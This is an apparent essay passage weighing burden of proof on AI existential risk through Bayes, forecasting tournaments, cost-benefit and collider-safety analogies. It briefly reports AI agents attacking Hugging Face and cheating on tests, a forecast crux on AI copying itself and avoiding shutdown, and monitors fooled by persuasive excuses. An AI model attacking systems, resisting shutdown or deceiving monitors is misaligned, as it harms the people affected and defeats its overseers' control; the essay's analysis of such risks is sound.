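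Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it predicted. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, had also reviewed Carlsmith's report. Kokotajlo put Disempowerment at 95 percent and the overall risk at 65 percent, while Lifland put them at 80 and 30 percent. Their success with *AI 2027* is a reason to take their view of the pace of AI seriously, and perhaps their reasons for expecting little time to react. It is much weaker evidence for their estimates of Disempowerment, because the events the scenario has got right so far don't include a contest between AI and people determined to stop it.

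## Who must prove what

Nobody's forecasting record can settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, so both sides argue about who must supply the evidence. AI Impacts held that anyone who predicts the destruction of everything bears a high burden of proof. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, asks for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

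These demands are compatible, because one concerns what to believe and the other concerns what to do. Someone who smells smoke at night may think a neighbour's barbecue is by far the most likely cause and still get up to check the kitchen. We need much more evidence to believe that the house is on fire than to decide to check.

### How much evidence a belief needs

People who think the burden is high often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives this slogan an exact meaning:

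odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

- The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.
- The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

An extraordinary claim has a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 20 to 999, or a probability of only about 2 percent.

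| Prior | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 999 |
| 1% | 17% | 99 |
| 10% | 69% | 9 |

Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still reach estimates of 2 percent and 69 percent without either making a mistake.

Several pieces of ordinary evidence can together be as strong as one extraordinary piece. Three findings that each have a likelihood ratio of 10 have a combined ratio of 1,000, but only if they are independent. Three essays that all rest on instrumental convergence are not independent, so they count for little more than one.

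The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the likelihood ratio is to judge. We might expect such an attack in a world where AI eventually takes control, but agents could also cheat on tests in a world where people stay in charge. If the attack was twice as likely in the first world as in the second, it raises a 0.1 percent prior to about 0.2 percent and a 10 percent prior to about 18 percent.

Someone with a low prior for the destruction of humanity need not doubt the achievement step, as Wallace's estimates for Carlsmith's premises showed.

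### Where a prior could come from

One possible starting point is how long humanity has already survived. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant yearly risk from natural causes and estimates which levels of risk fit the fossil record. Our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the risk had been one in 14,000 a year, its chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, which suggests a risk below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01 percent a century.

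That figure can't serve as a prior for AI, because it covers asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards that our ancestors lived with. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that they can give no similar guarantee for new hazards such as nuclear or biological warfare. If a house has stood for 200 years without burning down, its chimney is probably safe, but we can't use that record to judge a fireworks factory that opened next door last week. Even for natural hazards the figure may be too low. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) repeat the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that it leaves out how old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

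Another problem with a record of survival is that nobody can observe their own extinction. Everyone who looks back will find that their species has survived so far, whether the risk was low or they were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters for natural risks. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that survived to study their past would mostly have developed science unusually early and have a history of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is 200,000 years long. In their simplest model, correcting for this effect changes the limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if developing science takes a nearly fixed amount of time, which they consider implausible.

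We can't get the same reassurance about recent technology because the record is too short, and for superhuman AI there is no record. With a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity would have about a 45 percent chance of surviving 80 years, roughly how long nuclear weapons have existed.

Failed predictions of doom are another possible source. Every past prediction of human extinction was bound to look wrong, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are more informative, because people would have been around to notice if they had come true. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention the half-century-old fear that population growth would bring civilisation down. Researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak and start falling this century.

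Another popular example is the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, but organisations had first spent heavily on repairing their software, and a warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. The millennium bug is therefore a poor guide to the AI Impacts argument, which is about what happens if nobody takes special precautions.

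The last candidate is the record of new technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity. The *rule of succession* is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. It gives an event that has never happened in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If we count 1,000 important inventions, the chance for the next is about 0.1 percent. If we count only inventions that could plausibly kill most people, there may be three, and the chance is 20 percent. The answer depends almost entirely on which inventions we think AI resembles, and no earlier invention made its own plans.

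Someone who is undecided between these two lists and weights them equally gets a prior of about 10 percent. That average isn't neutral either, because anyone can raise it by adding a frightening comparison. These records are a good reason to distrust very confident priors in either direction, but we can't use them to choose between starting at 0.1 percent and starting at 10 percent.

### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

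In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't thought about the arguments for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023, an *adversarial collaboration* in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed.

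The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. They also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100.

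| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

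The groups barely converged. At the end, raising the median sceptic's estimate to the median concerned estimate would still have required evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent makes them look more dismissive than they were. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so billions of people living permanently under AI control would not count. Most sceptics expected AI to eventually overtake humans as the main force in the world, but centuries later than the concerned group did.

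One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

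They report that sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger instead of theory. But the sceptic with the median response to this question would have raised their estimate only from 1.1 to 1.3 percent after such a demonstration. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which means the demonstration would have been very weak evidence for that person.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, because a long chain of things would have to go wrong. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humanity would go on surviving alongside something smarter than itself, because that would require a long chain of things to go right. The principle can't settle the disagreement,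 because each side has already used its own prior to decide which claim needs extraordinary evidence.

In the study, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which is good evidence that they understand each other. The study is weak evidence about which side is right, because the institute chose 22 people who disagreed and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast such events decades ahead. The groups also trusted different people. The concerned participants would have learned a lot from news that alignment researchers had changed their minds, while the median sceptic would have learned nothing from it.

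### Explaining destruction or explaining survival

Philosophers have the same dispute about where to start. Thorstad considers it a strong claim that many AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and argues that it needs "a correspondingly strong argument". Thorstad also argues that the case for existential risk from AI should be strong enough to justify the attention it has received from policymakers, including a summit held by governments and a bill passed by California's legislature.

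Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to offer survival stories, which explain how humanity will survive, and not merely to find faults in stories about AI killing everyone. Survival stories may sound speculative too.

Thorstad's rule is reasonable, but it applies to confident denials too. If an argument for catastrophe fails, a reader should go back to the probability they had before hearing it, which may not be close to zero. When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, his overall estimate was 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. That is also a strong claim, and gaps in the leading arguments for power-seeking are not enough to support it.

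The demand for survival stories has a different weakness, which is that it assumes destruction will happen unless something prevents it. Whether powerful misaligned agents would succeed by default is the question at issue in the achievement step, so the demand assumes the point in dispute. A sceptic who rejects that step could just as fairly ask for a detailed story of how the AI wins.

The demand is fairer when made of someone who already accepts that a system is far more capable than its opponents and wants to harm them. It is then natural to ask how people would stop the system, and saying that people usually cope is a poor answer.

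Neither side bears a special burden of proof when the question is what to believe. The probabilities of survival and destruction must add up to 100 percent, whichever one we ask about. Someone who says 5 percent when asked about destruction and 80 percent when asked about survival has left 15 percentage points unaccounted for. Asking both questions is an equally useful check on optimists and pessimists.

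### When a small probability is enough to act

Decisions are different, because one kind of mistake can do far more harm than the other. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency departments investigate many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that unequal harms justify unequal burdens of proof, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

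In its simplest form, the calculation is that a precaution is worthwhile if

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × loss > cost of the precaution

A hypothetical safety programme costs $10 billion and removes one hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is. If we count only the eight billion people alive now and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, the results are as follows.

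| Chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (concerned group) | 16 million | $625 |
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 96,000 | $104,000 |
| 0.00002% (Thorstad's review) | 16 | $625 million |

American regulators typically consider a safety rule worthwhile if it costs less than about $10 million for each death it prevents. By that standard, both groups in the adversarial collaboration should support the programme, and only someone as confident as Thorstad was should oppose it. Some of the sceptics saw this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one says that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another sees no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most people dying.

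That second remark is true only of precautions that do little harm. A long ban on advanced AI, for example, might halve the risk of catastrophe but delay medical advances that would have saved 20 million people. The ban would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, only if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.5 percent. It would save an expected 800 million people at the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent, but fewer than five million at the sceptics' 0.12 percent, which is less than the number lost to the delay. Bengio accepts that caution could mean finding a cure for cancer a little later and thinks the delay is worth it, but that depends on how likely catastrophe is, how much the precaution reduces the risk, and how many lives the delay would lose.

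### Wild claims and unreliable numbers

This reasoning seems to give power to anyone who makes a frightening enough claim. In the thought experiment *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe it, but the stranger can keep raising the promised sum until even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth more than the wallet. Critics say warnings about AI work the same way.

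Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good reply for an estimate of 20 percent, and even for 0.12 percent, or about one in 800, since people routinely insure against less likely events. It doesn't help someone who says that even a one-in-a-trillion chance would justify drastic action, because the same reasoning would justify spending as much on any number of other imaginary threats.

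Price's reply also relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless for this purpose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. But governments have to set priorities and sensibly spend little time on the risk of an alien invasion. If forecasters' estimates are guesses, multiplying them by eight billion lives makes them look more reliable than they are.

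A minister without a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe can ask how high it would have to be to justify the spending. If a life is valued at $10 million, the $10 billion safety programme is worth its cost when the probability is above about one in 80,000. The minister then only has to judge whether the risk is above that threshold, and nearly every published estimate is far above it.

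For the long ban, the threshold is 0.5 percent, which falls between the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much more serious for expensive policies than for cheap ones. Both calculations also depend on the share of the risk that the policy would remove, which people argue about less. A ban that careless developers ignored might remove none of the risk, or might increase it.

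### One decision or many

Instead of multiplying, governments could follow the *precautionary principle*, roughly the rule that they should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that the result depends on how many decisions we consider together. The principle allows the release of one slightly better AI system, because that adds very little risk, but it may forbid all such releases if we consider them as a single policy.

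Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and each release adds 0.05 percent. Every release is well within the limit, but 100 of them add up to a chance of almost 5 percent. In practice the limit would also be vague, so no single release would clearly be the one that crossed it. The principle does not specify whether a government should apply the limit to each release or to all of them together.

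This problem affects rules with a threshold, but not the multiplication above, which includes small risks as well as large ones. A 0.05 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of four million lives, which a developer would have to weigh against the benefits of that one release.

Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series, given how they have handled climate change. They might wait for an accident to provide the evidence. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be treating the accident's victims merely as a means of protecting others. The accident would also have to be bad enough to bring about a ban, but not so bad that nobody recovered.

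### When the safety argument may be wrong

Somebody who thinks a risk is negligible usually has an argument for that, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

- X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound.
- P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure that a safety report gives.
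- P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. Studies of scientific papers suggest that one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate of that possibility. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

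Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists who studied this found no significant risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

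Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths, the chance of a disaster that would kill all 6.5 billion people has to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

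The safety report for an earlier collider in New York had such a flaw, which the experts missed. It relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic rays collide all the time without destroying planets. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however common such disasters are. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, they corrected for this and still concluded that the yearly risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion, so the report's conclusion was right.

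The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the level of risk considered acceptable in the report. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he calculated that one of the published limits on the risk was compatible with an expected 120 deaths over ten years. Few people would approve an experiment whose designers said it might kill 120 bystanders.

Some readers objected that nobody can prove dropping a pencil is safe either. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. With AI, people have at least described how a disaster could happen. But a precaution can also backfire, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful developer, and that risk should be counted too.

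The formula makes extreme confidence about AI hard to defend. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five million, but there is a 1 percent chance that their reasoning is flawed and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is 0.05 percent, about 2,500 times higher than their estimate. Likewise, if someone is 99.99 percent sure of catastrophe, but there is a 10 percent chance that their argument is wrong and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, they should lower their estimate to about 92 percent. But the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is a guess, and it depends on the same disputed priors as before.

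Physicists could reduce their uncertainty about collider safety by adding independent arguments. Any black holes a collider made should evaporate at once. Even if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made similar ones, and any that could quickly swallow the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. AI developers have no such evidence from nature, since nobody knows of a natural case in which something like superhuman AI appeared and did no harm, but they can combine safety methods. If two methods each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 cases. But if both rely on the same monitor, and a persuasive excuse can fool it, the second adds little protection.

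### Making developers show that AI is safe

In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in freezing weather. As Price recounts, NASA officials objected to the advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died after the launch. In effect, the engineers had to show that the launch was dangerous, when NASA could have asked the managers to show that it was safe. NASA's management had aimed for a failure rate of one in 100,000, while its own engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

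Several proposals would give AI developers the burden of proof that NASA's managers avoided. The most demanding is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban would remain if there were never enough evidence of safety. That could be a serious drawback, because a fairly small group of dissenting scientists could prevent a consensus even if the technology were safe.

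In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A limit on total ability partly avoids Vredenburgh's problem, because many small steps would eventually reach the limit. But "adequate" is vague, so the burden of proof would depend on who judged the safeguards and whether that judge could refuse to raise the limit.

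In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same month, Dario Amodei proposes legislation that would let development continue by default. He opposes a general pause but wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. This plan is far less burdensome than a ban, so a much lower probability of catastrophe would justify it.

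A wait helps only if people discover the danger before the wait ends. In 2026, OpenAI took 69 days from the first known message between its agents to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic took from January to August to find the earliest of its four intrusions, and a 90-day wait would have ended months before that discovery.
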